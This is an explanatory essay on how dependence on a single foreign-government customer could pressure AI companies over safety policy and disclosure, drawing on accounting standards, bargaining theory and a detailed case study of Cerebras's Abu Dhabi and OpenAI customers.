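# When one foreign government is an AI company's dominant customer

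## The buyers, the sellers and the decisions at stake

Some AI companies earn a large part of their revenue from a foreign government, or from companies, universities and funds it controls. If the share is large enough, losing that customer would force the company to shrink, find new money or close. People who work on AI safety and governance worry that such a company will loosen its safety rules, keep quiet about problems or allow uses it would otherwise turn down. Whether that happens is an empirical question, and a large customer may not change how a company behaves.

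Suppose a developer of language models earns 60% of its revenue from one foreign state, whose interior ministry uses its model to search police files. In spring the ministry asks for a version without the filter that stops the model from identifying people in photographs. In summer an intruder breaks into the ministry's copy of the model, and the ministry asks the developer to tell nobody. By autumn the ministry wants to use the model to rank citizens by how likely they are to join a protest, which the developer's contract terms forbid. The developer can refuse each time, but most of the money for its payroll comes from that state's treasury.

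### Safety policy, disclosure and refusal

The filter is part of the developer's safety policy, its rules for testing, securing, releasing and restricting its models. Removing it for one customer is probably a small engineering job. Exceptions to other parts of a safety policy have more serious drawbacks. For example, a developer may require that the weights of its best model, the file of numbers that makes the model work, stay on machines it controls. A government may want the weights on its own servers, with good reason, so that a foreign company can't cut off its ministries' access to the model. But agreeing would create another place from which a thief could copy the file.

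The company has to decide what to disclose about the break-in to regulators, investors, other customers and the public. If the intruder used a flaw in the developer's software, other customers may have the same flaw and cannot guard against it until somebody tells them. The company also has to decide what to disclose about its dependence on the state, including how much of its revenue comes from the state and on what terms.

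Refusal has two meanings here. Company refusal is a decision by managers to decline a contract, forbid a use in the contract terms (the use policy) or cut off an account. Model refusal occurs when a model declines to answer a request because of its training or because of filters and instructions that the developer added later. A developer can keep a strict use policy on its website and still ship a government version that answers everything. A dominant customer might also want more model refusal, for example when users ask about the ruling family, so a count of refusals is not very useful unless readers also know what the model declined to do and who wanted it to decline.

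Changes in a model's answers are also easier for outsiders to detect than decisions about sales. Anyone with access to a model can send it the same questions every month and compare the answers, but companies rarely disclose the sales they quietly agree to or turn down.

### When a customer is dominant

A customer is dominant if losing it would threaten the seller's survival or force the seller to change its plans. Accounting tables don't show this directly, because it depends on what would happen if the customer left. The closest public evidence is a disclosure required by ASC 280, the US accounting standard on segment reporting. Under its paragraph on major customers, reproduced in PwC's accounting guide, a public company must disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, and must give the amount. It doesn't have to name the customer. A foreign government counts as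 a single customer, as does a group of entities that the company knows to be under common control.

Counting a government as one buyer can change what investors see. A company with revenue of $200 million might sell $8 million each to a foreign state's defence ministry, health ministry and customs service. If the three were separate firms, the company would not have to report them, because each accounts for only 4% of revenue. Counted as one buyer, they account for 12%, and the company has to report them.

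Universities and companies that a government founded are harder to classify. The international standard, IFRS 8, has the same 10% threshold, but the text published by the IFRS Foundation requires a company to judge whether a government and the entities it controls are a single customer, taking into account how economically integrated they are. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*, Cerebras, a Californian maker of AI chips, took about 86% of its 2025 revenue from two Abu Dhabi institutions. Cerebras lists the two separately and discloses in a footnote that they are related parties.

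A company must tell investors about a customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, but this threshold is a poor guide to dependence. Two companies could each report that one state provides 30% of their $100 million in revenue, and each could have direct costs of 20 cents per dollar of sales. Suppose one has fixed costs (salaries, leases, loan payments) of $50 million and the other has $75 million. If the state leaves, the company with lower fixed costs still makes $6 million a year, while the other goes from a $5 million profit to a $19 million loss.

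A customer's power over a seller also depends on how quickly the seller could replace it. Two unnamed customers supplied 39% of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2025, but Corporate Finance Institute's *Customer Concentration* points out that buyers were competing for Nvidia's chips and the company kept its bargaining power even with large clients. If one of the two had left, others would probably have bought the chips. Conversely, a state that buys only 8% of a company's output but hosts most of its data centres could do the company far more damage than one would expect from the state's share of sales.

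American rules rightly treat the harm from losing a customer separately from that customer's share of revenue. Deloitte's *Combination With Other Disclosure Requirements* explains that risks from customer concentration fall under a different standard, ASC 275, which requires a company to consider whether losing a customer would severely harm it in the near term. Regulation S-K, the US securities regulator's rules on what companies must describe in their filings, also covers dependence on customers, "including governmental customers". According to the text in Deloitte's *Subpart 229.100*, a company may have to discuss this dependence if the information is material to understanding the business. Until 2020, the regulation required a company to name a customer that provided 10% of revenue if losing that customer would also do the company material harm.

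A heavy government share can be good for profits. According to *Customer-Base Concentration, Investment, and Profitability* (2020), profitability rose with customer concentration among firms that had the US government as a major customer, and fell with it among firms that had major corporate customers. The proposed explanation is that the two kinds of customer affect uncertainty about demand differently. The finding concerns sales to the US government, though, and may not apply to sales to a foreign one. A profitable supplier may also still find it hard to refuse its dominant customer's demands.

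### States as buyers

A foreign sovereign is a state other than the one where the company is based, including its ministries, armed forces and agencies. Unlike a corporate buyer, it can make disclosing confidential information a crime. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, for instance, covers contractors who supply goods or services to ministers. An engineer who revealed a damaging flaw in a defence system could be prosecuted, whereas a private customer could at most sue over a confidentiality clause.

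States are also harder to sue. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, a foreign state is immune from suit in American courts unless an exception applies. The main exception covers commercial activity, which usually includes buying software, so an unpaid developer may still be able to sue. Collecting the money is harder, because creditors can generally seize only property that the state uses for commerce in the United States.

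A company's position also depends on how many government agencies it deals with and how closely they coordinate. If it quarrels with one ministry, another may delay the permit for its data centre, or a state fund may decide not to invest in its next share sale. In Abu Dhabi, the wealthiest emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the government council that works on AI research, investment and partnerships includes leading figures from AI investment and infrastructure, which should make coordination easy. In other countries the agencies compete, and a supplier with support in one can survive a dispute with another.

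Price is often a secondary concern for government buyers. The UAE and Saudi Arabia buy computing power partly to prepare for lower oil income and partly to gain a place in the AI supply chain that other countries cannot easily do without. A buyer with these aims may pay generously and stay for years, but it may also leave over a diplomatic dispute unrelated to the product.

State-linked entities do much of the buying. These are companies, universities and funds that a government owns, founded or steers but that are legally separate from it. A contract with a ministry is a contract with the state and comes with state secrecy and immunity. A state-owned company such as Humain, the AI company that belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, signs in its own name, and the government is not ordinarily liable for its debts. The company's managers have commercial targets and may care more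 about whether the machines work than about politics.

A public university buys for research, and its academics usually want to publish, which conflicts with secrecy. One example is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, one of Cerebras's two large customers. It still depends on the government that founded it for funding. A sovereign wealth fund, or state-owned investment fund, mostly buys shares and may never buy an AI product, but it can matter indirectly as a customer through the companies it holds. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi fund, has a stake in the AI company G42, Cerebras's other large customer.

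One test of dependence is whether one government could make all of these buyers leave at the same time. Clues include who owns the buyers, whether they share board members or a source of funds, and whether their orders rise and fall together.

### What each kind of seller can refuse

A model developer trains AI models and sells access to them. A cloud provider rents out computers, and a chip maker designs the processors inside them. What a company can refuse depends heavily on which of these it sells and on whether the customer already has the product.

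| Seller | What the customer receives | What the seller can still refuse afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer, model on its own servers | Answers to requests | Single requests, whole accounts, new features |
| Model developer, weights handed over | A copy of the model | Updates and support |
| Cloud provider | Time on computers | Accounts, extra capacity, uses it learns about |
| Chip maker | Hardware | Further shipments, repairs, software updates |

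The second row is the awkward one for safety policy, because a customer with the weights and some engineers can retrain the model until it no longer refuses, and the developer may never know. Cloud providers often promise not to look at what their customers compute, so they may first learn of a forbidden use from the press. A chip maker can decline to ship, but it has no practical way to block political questions on its processors.

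Some companies appear in more than one row. Cerebras, for example, sells systems and also rents out time on its own systems. Its behaviour can be evidence about disclosure and willingness to sell, but it reveals very little about pressure on what a model will answer.

### Export licences and CFIUS

The seller's own government, here called the home government, can also restrict sales. An export licence is its permission to send a controlled item to a buyer abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues licences for advanced chips and can attach licence conditions, which are duties such as keeping the item away from certain users. In Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, the company warns that it can export its products only with a licence or under an exception, and that it cannot guarantee it will get every licence it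 needs. The warning applies to sales to Abu Dhabi because the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the UAE in 2023. A further rule on exports to the country followed in 2026.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment for national security risks. It can demand changes to a deal, and the president can block one. A sales contract is not an investment, so a foreign state that bought no stake could in principle supply nearly all of an American company's revenue without a CFIUS review. G42 was both a customer of and an investor in Cerebras. According to the website 7wData, CFIUS examined G42's past ties to the Chinese company Huawei, which delayed Cerebras's first attempt at a stock market listing until clearance came in March 2025.

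### How much the public record shows about model developers

The clearest documented case of reliance on foreign state-linked buyers is Cerebras, a chip and cloud company. Evidence on model developers is mostly indirect. They also have public ties to foreign states, but these don't necessarily make them dependent on sales to those states. For example, the Saudi state-owned company Humain has agreed to set aside at least 50 megawatts of computing capacity for the next models of Cohere, a Canadian developer, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*. Humain is the supplier in that arrangement. Cohere could come to rely on Humain's data centres, which would give Humain leverage, but the capacity figure doesn't show how much Cohere earns from Saudi customers.

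State laboratories aren't examples of dependence on a foreign government either. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi develops models with public money, but its backer is its own government.

Reporting rules are part of the reason it is hard to tell whether an AI developer depends on one foreign government. ASC 280 requires only public companies to disclose major customers, so a privately held developer could earn most of its revenue from one foreign state without having to publish a figure. A listed developer could report the percentage without naming the customer. A developer's silence about its customers is therefore weak evidence of whether it is dependent, and anyone asking how a dependent developer would behave has to reason partly from companies that sell states other things, such as chips and weapons.

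## What bargaining theory predicts for a seller with one large buyer

Economists and sociologists have studied dependence on a powerful partner since at least the 1940s. The classic texts predate the AI industry and mostly aren't about sales to governments, but they make fairly definite predictions about what a large buyer can get out of a seller. In most of them, the buyer's share of the seller's revenue matters less than what each side could get elsewhere if the deal ended (its outside option).

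### Trade as a source of political influence

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman asked how a state could turn ordinary trade into political influence. Part of his answer was the "influence effect". As the economist Barry Eichengreen explains it, a dominant state can structure its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners more than they hurt the state itself. Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany, which in the 1930s bought a large share of the exports of several small countries in south-eastern Europe. Each supplied only a small part of Germany's imports, so a break in trade would have hurt them far more than it hurt Germany.

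On this account, the more a country gains from trade, the more it can lose. A state that wants influence should therefore pay well and buy things the seller would struggle to sell to anyone else. A generous contract would make an AI company more dependent than a stingy one for the same work. But a generous contract doesn't prove that a state is seeking influence, since it may be paying extra to get its machines sooner.

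Liu and Yang's *International Power* (2025) tested Hirschman's predictions by measuring how much influence a country could gain by threatening to disrupt trade. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), which suggests that size is a poor guide to leverage even between states.

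Applying a theory about countries to companies takes some care. *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade and the New Geoeconomics* (Debaere, 2025) describes geoeconomics as the study of how governments use economic strength to influence foreign entities they don't directly control. A foreign AI company fits that description. But a company can go bankrupt within months of losing its main customer, which doesn't happen to countries. A company can also change what it sells, and to whom, much faster than a farming country can change its crops.

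### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that it makes little sense to call a person or group powerful without specifying over whom, since someone who dominates one partner may be subservient to another. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A (Pab = Dba). B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Emerson left the exact formula for dependence to be settled by experiment.

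Under this definition, power is a potential, so a state can have a great deal of it over an AI developer and never use it. That power can also extend beyond the subject of the contract. In Emerson's example, someone who depends on another person for love and respect may follow that person into crime. Similarly, a state that buys police software could use its leverage to keep a break-in secret or to get a data centre built in a particular province.

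In their textbook, Scott and Davis apply the same reasoning to organisations, which can have little power over one exchange partner and a lot over another. A developer that dictates terms to thousands of small customers may therefore have little influence over the terms it agrees with its largest.

Emerson reports two experiments that support both halves of the definition. Members of small groups conformed more when they cared more about the group, and less when other groups accepted them. A company is very different from a small group, but the second result matters more for a seller with one large buyer.

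### A worked example

A hypothetical AI company has annual revenue of $500 million and an operating profit of $50 million. When it loses a dollar of sales, it saves only 40 cents in costs, so 60% of lost revenue is lost profit. If it loses a customer, its lost profit over the following year is its annual revenue, times the customer's share of that revenue, times the fraction of the lost sales it fails to replace, times 60%.

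| Customer's share of revenue | Lost sales replaced within a year | Profit lost | Operating result after the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | $12 million | $38 million profit |
| 30% | 20% | $72 million | $22 million loss |
| 80% | 20% | $192 million | $142 million loss |
| 80% | 90% | $24 million | $26 million profit |

In the last row, computing capacity is scarce and other buyers are waiting for it, so losing a customer with 80% of sales costs a third as much as losing the 30% customer in a slack market. If the company can replace only 20% of lost sales, any customer with more than about 21% of revenue can wipe out its profit by leaving. That threshold rises to about 33% if the company can replace half of lost sales, and if it can replace 90%, no single customer can wipe out its profit by leaving.

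Cerebras likewise depends less on Abu Dhabi if other buyers want its machines. But capacity in a data centre in the customer's territory may be hard to rent to anyone else, even in a shortage.

A seller can also lose its outside option while the buyer's share of its revenue stays the same. A company might sign a large contract when chips are scarce and feel free to refuse the buyer's requests because other customers are waiting. If new data centres open elsewhere two years later and the waiting list disappears, the company moves from the last row of the table to the one above it, with no change in what its accounts report about major customers.

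The example leaves out the company's cash reserves. A company with $400 million in the bank could survive the $142 million loss and take two years to find new customers, while a company that borrows to pay its staff could not. The example also assumes that replacement sales are as profitable as the old ones, which is doubtful if the departing state was paying a premium.

### Firms that need outside resources

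*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) extended Emerson's idea to organisations and the money, materials and customers they need from outside. A central term in the resulting theory, known as resource dependence theory, is criticality, which means how well an organisation can keep functioning without a given resource or without a market for its output. A resource can make up a tiny part of an organisation's needs and still be critical (Nienhüser, 2008, *Resource Dependence Theory*). For a model developer, such a resource might be electricity for one data centre, or a permit.

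Pfeffer and Salancik's theory, unlike Emerson's, also covers power inside the company. It holds that departments that deal with an organisation's most critical problems gain power over the others. In a developer that depends on one state contract, the team that manages the contract will probably win more of its arguments with the team that tests models for dangerous behaviour. Outsiders who control resources also influence who gets the top jobs, which Pfeffer and Salancik regard as a main channel of outside control. A state might make clear which candidate for chief executive it would prefer to work with, even if it never comments on a filter.

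Bargaining theory also predicts that complying with one demand makes an organisation more likely to face others, because the other side takes its success as a sign that the next attempt will work. A small exception to a safety policy could therefore matter more than it seems to at the time.

Pfeffer and Salancik tested the theory on governments as buyers. Israeli managers whose firms made a larger share of their sales to the government said they would give up more profit to invest in a development area the government had created. American defence contractors that depended more on the government replied more positively to women who asked about jobs, which the researchers used to measure willingness to comply with affirmative action law. These results fit the theory, but both are correlations and involve the firm's own government. The Israeli study also measured managers' stated willingness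 to accept a lower return, which is weaker evidence than an actual investment.

Nienhüser judged the theory well confirmed overall. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) discusses a less favourable view, which it traces to Pfeffer, that the theory had become little more than an appealing metaphor. Nienhüser does identify one weakness that is serious for the question here. Pfeffer and Salancik list many ways an organisation can respond to pressure, such as complying, creating the impression that it has already complied, withholding information or looking for other sources of money, but they don't derive the conditions under which it will choose each one. The theory therefore fits both a developer that removes its filter and one that signs up twenty new customers so that it can keep the filter.

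### Hold-up

A company can start a contract with plenty of alternatives and lose them by carrying it out. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this with a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and the investment costs another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. The only other interested publisher would pay $3,500 a day.

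Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim it can't afford the agreed�price and offer a little over $3,500. The owner will lose money on the investment but would lose more by switching publishers. The publisher can therefore extract almost $2,000 a day, even if a dozen press owners competed for the contract at the start. Economists call this hold-up. Klein and colleagues build on the work of Oliver Williamson, who had earlier written of "ex post small numbers opportunism", which can arise when a deal leaves each side with few alternative partners.

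AI companies can make many investments of this kind for a state, such as building a data centre in its territory or training a model on its dialects and legal code. Suppose a developer spends $60 million adapting a model to one state's police records and expects $100 million in fees. If the next best customer would pay $10 million for the adapted model, the state can extract up to $90 million once the work is complete. Instead of seeking a lower price, the state could keep paying the full $100 million and ask the developer to remove the filter. The developer would then have to agree or lose $90 million in revenue. Klein and colleagues wrote about prices and quality, but their logic applies equally to safety concessions.

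Klein and colleagues observe that even a clearly enforceable contract leaves room for hold-up, because the threat of delay during a lawsuit can be enough to win concessions. In a footnote, they call the relevance to private investment in politically unstable countries "painfully obvious". A foreign state's immunity from many lawsuits makes the problem worse.

Sellers who foresee hold-up tend to protect themselves by making fewer investments that are useful to only one buyer. The theory therefore predicts a large difference between two developers that earn the same share of revenue from one state if only one of them sells the state its standard model with little adaptation. That developer can refuse the state more freely because it has less to lose.

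The buyer also has reasons for restraint. If a state exploits one supplier, others may stay away or charge more. The blog post *That Great Klein (1996) Paper* (2009) describes Klein's later concept of a self-enforcing range, within which conditions can change without causing hold-up because each side fears retaliation and a loss of reputation. Outside the range, a party gains more by breaking the understanding than it loses through retaliation and a damaged reputation. A new ruler, a war or a rival model at half the price could each move a relationship outside the range. Ten years without hold-up are therefore only modest evidence that a state customer will not attempt it later.

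### Compliance without a demand

In anticipatory compliance, a company changes its conduct to suit a customer that has made no demand. Suppose managers at the invented company from the table believe that keeping the filter adds ten percentage points to the chance that the 80% customer leaves. In a slack market, that is an expected loss of $19.2 million. If dropping the filter would cost $5 million in business from other customers, the managers could decide to drop it without calling the ministry, which may never learn that they considered it.

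People often comply without calculating what they gain or lose. Emerson uses the term "cost reduction" for a process in which the weaker party changes its values so that meeting the stronger party's demands hurts less. In a company, this could happen without any bad intent. Engineers who work with the ministry every day may come to see the filter as a clumsy rule written for a different country. Those who disagree may move to other projects or leave, and after a few years nobody would describe shipping without the filter as a concession.

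An investigator who read every message between such a company and its customer could find no evidence of pressure. Emerson held that power becomes visible only when a demand meets resistance, so if the company never resists, its correspondence will look the same as that of a company under no pressure. Its internal records might show a product decision with a technical reason attached, and that reason might even be true.

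Anyone who treats the absence of a demand as a sign of influence can find influence anywhere, so this argument needs predictions that could turn out false. If it is right, a company's safety policy should loosen as its dependence grows and tighten again after it finds other buyers. The large customer should get exceptions that smaller customers asked for and didn't get. Similar companies without a dominant customer should not make the same changes at the same time. If the changes don't follow any of these patterns, a simpler explanation is probably better, for example that the filter worked badly.

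Companies can also misjudge what a dominant customer wants. Pfeffer and Salancik emphasise that managers respond to their own perception of what outsiders want, and that organisations don't always recognise the demands on them. A developer might train its model to avoid every question about a ruling family when the government cared only about one pending court case. The customer's dominance would then have changed the model, and the developer would have restricted it less if it had asked the government what it wanted.

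### How a weak bargainer can tie its own hands

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that one kind of weakness, being unable to give in, can be an advantage in a negotiation. His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The buyer can't convince the seller that $16,000 is the limit, because the seller knows the buyer would pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party not to pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if they do. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost $22,000 in total, which is more than it is worth to the buyer, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

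A developer could try something similar before it signs with a state. It could publish a rule that no customer gets a model without the filter, and promise its other customers that they may cancel if it breaks the rule. When the ministry asks for an exception, the developer can point to the contracts it could lose by granting one.

A pledge to other customers works best for companies that depend less on the state, which are also the companies that need it least. In the example, if the state accounts for 30% of revenue, the other customers account for $350 million. Losing all of them, with 20% replaced, would cost the developer $168 million in profit, while losing the state would cost $72 million, so the pledge is believable. If the state accounts for 80%, the others provide only $100 million, and losing all of them would cost $48 million, against $192 million for the state. Both sides can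 then see that the developer would rather break its pledge.

Schelling's account of reputation supports the same prediction. A union that bargains with many employers can argue that a concession to one would weaken it with all the others. An employer that deals only with that union can't make this argument. A developer with one big customer is in the employer's position, and a state with many suppliers is in the union's. The developer also has no public reputation at stake if outsiders can't learn what the state asked for or received. Schelling notes that a party at a disadvantage may try to exclude the public for this reason, which a state with secrecy laws can easily do.

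A heavily dependent seller has to take the choice away from its managers. Schelling's example is a negotiator whose authority comes from a legislature that won't meet again in time to change the instructions. For a company, a separate body might hold a veto over changes to the safety policy, or a law in the home country might forbid the change. The foreign government can still try to get whoever holds the veto to release the company, just as a house seller could offer a third party a small sum to cancel the buyer's bet that he won't pay above a certain price. The veto works better if its holder doesn't depend on the same revenue.

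Committing publicly is also risky. If the state has publicly insisted on a version without the filter and the developer has publicly ruled it out, neither can back down, and the deal may collapse even though both would have preferred a compromise. The company would then lose $192 million, so some managers will reasonably decide not to commit.

### Objections to the argument

The state may need the seller as much as the seller needs the state. If its police have built their work around one model and would take 18 months to switch, a threat to leave tomorrow isn't very convincing. The press owner in Klein and colleagues' example can likewise threaten to withdraw the press and leave the publisher with no newspaper. There is some evidence that buyers benefit from mutual dependence. Gulati and Sytch (2007) found that joint dependence between manufacturers and their suppliers improved how procurement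 relationships performed for the manufacturer, partly through joint action and better exchange of information. When the manufacturer had more power than the supplier, its own performance suffered. This gives a state reason to be cautious about squeezing a good supplier.

But mutual dependence protects the developer less than it seems to. Emerson argued that when two parties have equal power, each can still exert a lot of control over the other. Gulati and Sytch measured performance, which can be very good even while the supplier quietly relaxes its rules. The balance can also shift, for example once the state has its own copy of the weights.

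Private customers can exert the same kind of pressure. *Interorganizational Determinants of Promotion* found that elite law firms whose corporate clients had women in top positions increased their number of women partners. The effect was stronger for firms with few clients, as resource dependence theory predicts. None of the theories gives a customer extra weight merely for being a foreign government. A bank that provides 60% of a developer's revenue should have about as much leverage from that revenue as a ministry that provides the same share.

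Any difference between a foreign government and an equally large private customer has to come from what states control besides their spending, such as permits and secrecy laws, or from what they want. A bank, for example, is unlikely to care how a model describes a border dispute. To show that a foreign government as such changes a developer's conduct, researchers would have to compare it with a private customer of similar size, because evidence that large customers get favours would not be enough.

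A state may also want stricter safety. The theories predict that a dependent seller moves towards its customer's preferences, but not what those preferences are. Pfeffer and Salancik's defence contractors, for example, moved towards compliance with a law that protected job applicants. A government that runs hospitals or power stations on a foreign model has good reason to demand more testing, tighter security around the weights and prompt warning of flaws. A developer that depended on such a customer might adopt a better safety policy than it would have chosen for itself. The same government could want thorough testing for its power stations and no limits on how its police use the model, so even for one company, there may be no single answer to whether dependence is good or bad for safety.

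Foreign revenue may also help a company resist its own government, which can be a demanding customer too, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates. Emerson lists finding other sources of what a powerful partner provides as one of four ways to rebalance an unequal relationship. Suppose the home government provides 30% of the invented company's revenue. If the company can replace 20% of those sales, losing them costs $72 million and makes it unprofitable. If foreign buyers would replace 70%, the cost falls to $27 million and the company stays profitable, so its managers can afford to refuse the government's demands. The protection is greatest when the foreign revenue comes from several countries. A company that reduces its reliance on its home government by selling mostly to one foreign state still has a dominant customer, and its home government can still block the exports it depends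 on.

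## Securities filings: Cerebras and its customers in Abu Dhabi

Cerebras is a real company with something close to the 80% customer in the worked example. It makes a processor the size of a dinner plate from a whole silicon wafer. The company applied to list its shares in the United States in 2024 and again in 2026, so it had to publish how much of its revenue came from each large customer. The filings show its exposure to Abu Dhabi in detail but contain much less about how that exposure affected its decisions.

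### How much Abu Dhabi buys

The annual figures below come from Cerebras's *Risk Factors* (2026), the warnings to investors in its second application to list its shares. The quarterly figures come from the report Cerebras completed in June 2026. G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company, and MBZUAI is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

| Period | Total revenue | G42 | MBZUAI | Both |
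|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $290.3 million | 85% | not stated | at least 85% |
| 2025 | $510.0 million | 24% | 62% | 86% |
| First quarter of 2025 | $99.5 million | 64% | 24% | 88% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $193.4 million | 11% | 63% | 74% |

Abu Dhabi's share of Cerebras's revenue barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but most of the buying shifted abruptly from G42 to MBZUAI. From April to December 2025, MBZUAI supplied about 71% of revenue and G42 about 14%, calculated by subtracting first-quarter figures from full-year figures.

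Abu Dhabi spent about $143 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from about $88 million a year earlier. Its share of Cerebras's sales still fell, because sales to everyone else grew faster, from about $12 million to $50 million.

Cerebras's breakdown of revenue by region does not show how much came from foreign customers, because the company assigns revenue to the place where it bills the customer. For the first quarter of 2025, it reported $74.9 million from the United States and $24.6 million from Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Since the two Abu Dhabi institutions supplied 88% of that quarter's revenue, Cerebras must have billed more than $60 million of their purchases in the United States. One likely reason is that the first of the Condor Galaxy supercomputers, which Cerebras built with G42, was in California.

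The filings also show that G42 accounted for 91.0% of Cerebras's unpaid customer bills at the end of 2024, and MBZUAI for 77.9% a year later. By the end of March 2026, MBZUAI's share was down to 41%, G42's was 13%, and a third customer that Cerebras doesn't name accounted for 32%. MBZUAI's 77.9% at the end of 2025 was only about $39 million, while Cerebras held $354 million in customer deposits on that date. The balance sheet doesn't divide the deposits by customer, but any customer that has paid in advance also has something to lose by leaving.

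Cerebras could probably survive the loss of both Abu Dhabi customers. In the first quarter of 2026, it kept about 45 cents of each dollar of sales after direct costs. Losing their $143 million in sales without replacing them would have increased its operating loss from $15 million to about $79 million. But it had $2.2 billion in unrestricted cash and investments at the end of March, and its share sale in May raised another $6.2 billion. At the end of 2024, it had $582 million in cash, and G42 alone supplied 85% of revenue. Abu Dhabi therefore probably lost the power to threaten Cerebras's survival while its customers still supplied most of the company's revenue, though losing them could still force Cerebras to change its plans.

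### One customer or two

In the notes to its accounts, Cerebras calls MBZUAI "Customer A" and G42 "Customer B", though it names both elsewhere in the same report. It describes them as related parties in a footnote but doesn't explain why there. Under American accounting rules, the term covers organisations under common control, but also cases where one party can significantly influence the other, or where a third party can significantly influence both.

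Two buyers count as one customer if they are under common control. Significant influence is a lower standard, so Cerebras can call the two buyers related and still list them separately without contradiction.

Public information links both institutions to the same government but doesn't prove common control. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, has long chaired G42. G42's shareholders include Mubadala and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and took a board seat. Abu Dhabi's government founded MBZUAI in 2019, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was one of the university's first trustees.

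The pattern of orders is also weak evidence that one budget paid for both buyers' machines. In 2025, MBZUAI bought more when G42 bought less, as might well happen if they shared a budget. But Cerebras records hardware revenue all at once, when the customer takes control of the machines, so the timing of a few large shipments could produce the same pattern.

UAE Preferred's *UAE Perspectives* (2026) adds the two Abu Dhabi customers together as UAE organisations. That is better for assessing political dependence, because Cerebras could lose both customers in a dispute with one, even if no one formally controls both.

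Listing the two Abu Dhabi customers separately has hidden little so far, because both have been above the 10% threshold for the table of major customers. But G42 accounted for only 11% of revenue in early 2026. If its share fell to 9%, Cerebras could drop it from the table, which would then show one customer with 63% of revenue when Abu Dhabi was supplying 72%.

### G42's shares and the delayed listing

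According to the business news outlet EnterpriseAM, G42 also agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares by April 2025, and the two companies voluntarily notified CFIUS because the shares carried voting rights. G42's past ties to Huawei concerned the committee, although G42 had signed an agreement with the US government to cut them and sell all its Chinese investments. Cerebras and G42 then changed the deal to non-voting shares, which did not require a review, so that they could withdraw the notice.

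G42 gave up the votes it had negotiated even though it was supplying most of Cerebras's revenue, which is some evidence that the largest customer does not always get its way. But G42 also stood to gain from agreeing, because a listing would make any shares it owned easier to sell. Giving up the votes also did not reduce its leverage as a buyer, which came from its orders.

The listing still took more than a year. Cerebras raised $1.1 billion from private investors in 2025, at a valuation of $8.1 billion, and soon after withdrew its first prospectus amid scrutiny from US regulators, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). By late December, G42 was no longer on Cerebras's list of investors.

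But that same month, Cerebras gave G42 a warrant (the right to buy shares at a fixed price) for 1.86 million non-voting shares at one cent each. In April 2026, it gave G42 a second warrant, for 1.66 million shares at the same price. G42 used both in full, paying about $35,000 for shares that Cerebras had valued at about $302 million when it issued the warrants. These shares made up about 1.6% of the company in June. G42 had probably sold none of them by then, because its two blocks and a small block bought by a Canadian landlord add up exactly to the number of non-voting shares outstanding.

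Cerebras accounts for the warrants as a discount, deducting it from revenue as the related sales come in. The December warrant alone was worth about $152 million, more than the roughly $122 million G42 spent with Cerebras in all of 2025. That comparison exaggerates the discount, which covers purchases that could run until 2031, but the discount is still large. Cerebras has made similar concessions to American customers. In the third quarter of 2026, warrants reduced its revenue by $36.4 million, to $210.8 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Customers as a group therefore got back about 15% of their spending as shares.

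Cerebras filed its second application to list on 17 April 2026, and trading began on 14 May. According to Fortune's *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO* (2026), investors in 2024 had worried about customer concentration and G42. They now rushed to buy the shares, even though 86% of Cerebras's 2025 revenue had come from Abu Dhabi, slightly more than G42's share the year before. Since 2024, demand for AI chips had grown and Cerebras had signed a very large contract with OpenAI. Investors seem to have cared more about whether Cerebras could replace the Abu Dhabi revenue than about how large it was.

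### OpenAI as the next dominant customer

OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, agreed in December 2025 to buy computing capacity from Cerebras that draws 750 megawatts of electricity. Cerebras expects to install it in stages between 2026 and 2028, and OpenAI can order another 1,250 megawatts for use by the end of 2030. In its May 2026 prospectus, Cerebras valued the deal at more than $20 billion, or about 40 times its 2025 revenue.

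OpenAI isn't listed among Cerebras's major customers for the first quarter of 2026 because it accounted for $16.9 million, just under 9% of revenue, and the threshold for listing is 10%. In the same quarter, it lent Cerebras $1.0 billion. The 10% rule is based on past sales, so it can leave out a customer on whom most of a company's plans depend.

At the end of March, Cerebras had contracts for $25.0 billion of future revenue, much of it from OpenAI. It expected to record 16% of the total within two years, or about $2 billion a year. If G42 and MBZUAI kept buying at their first-quarter rate, they would spend about $570 million a year, less than 30% of revenue. OpenAI could then easily supply more than half.

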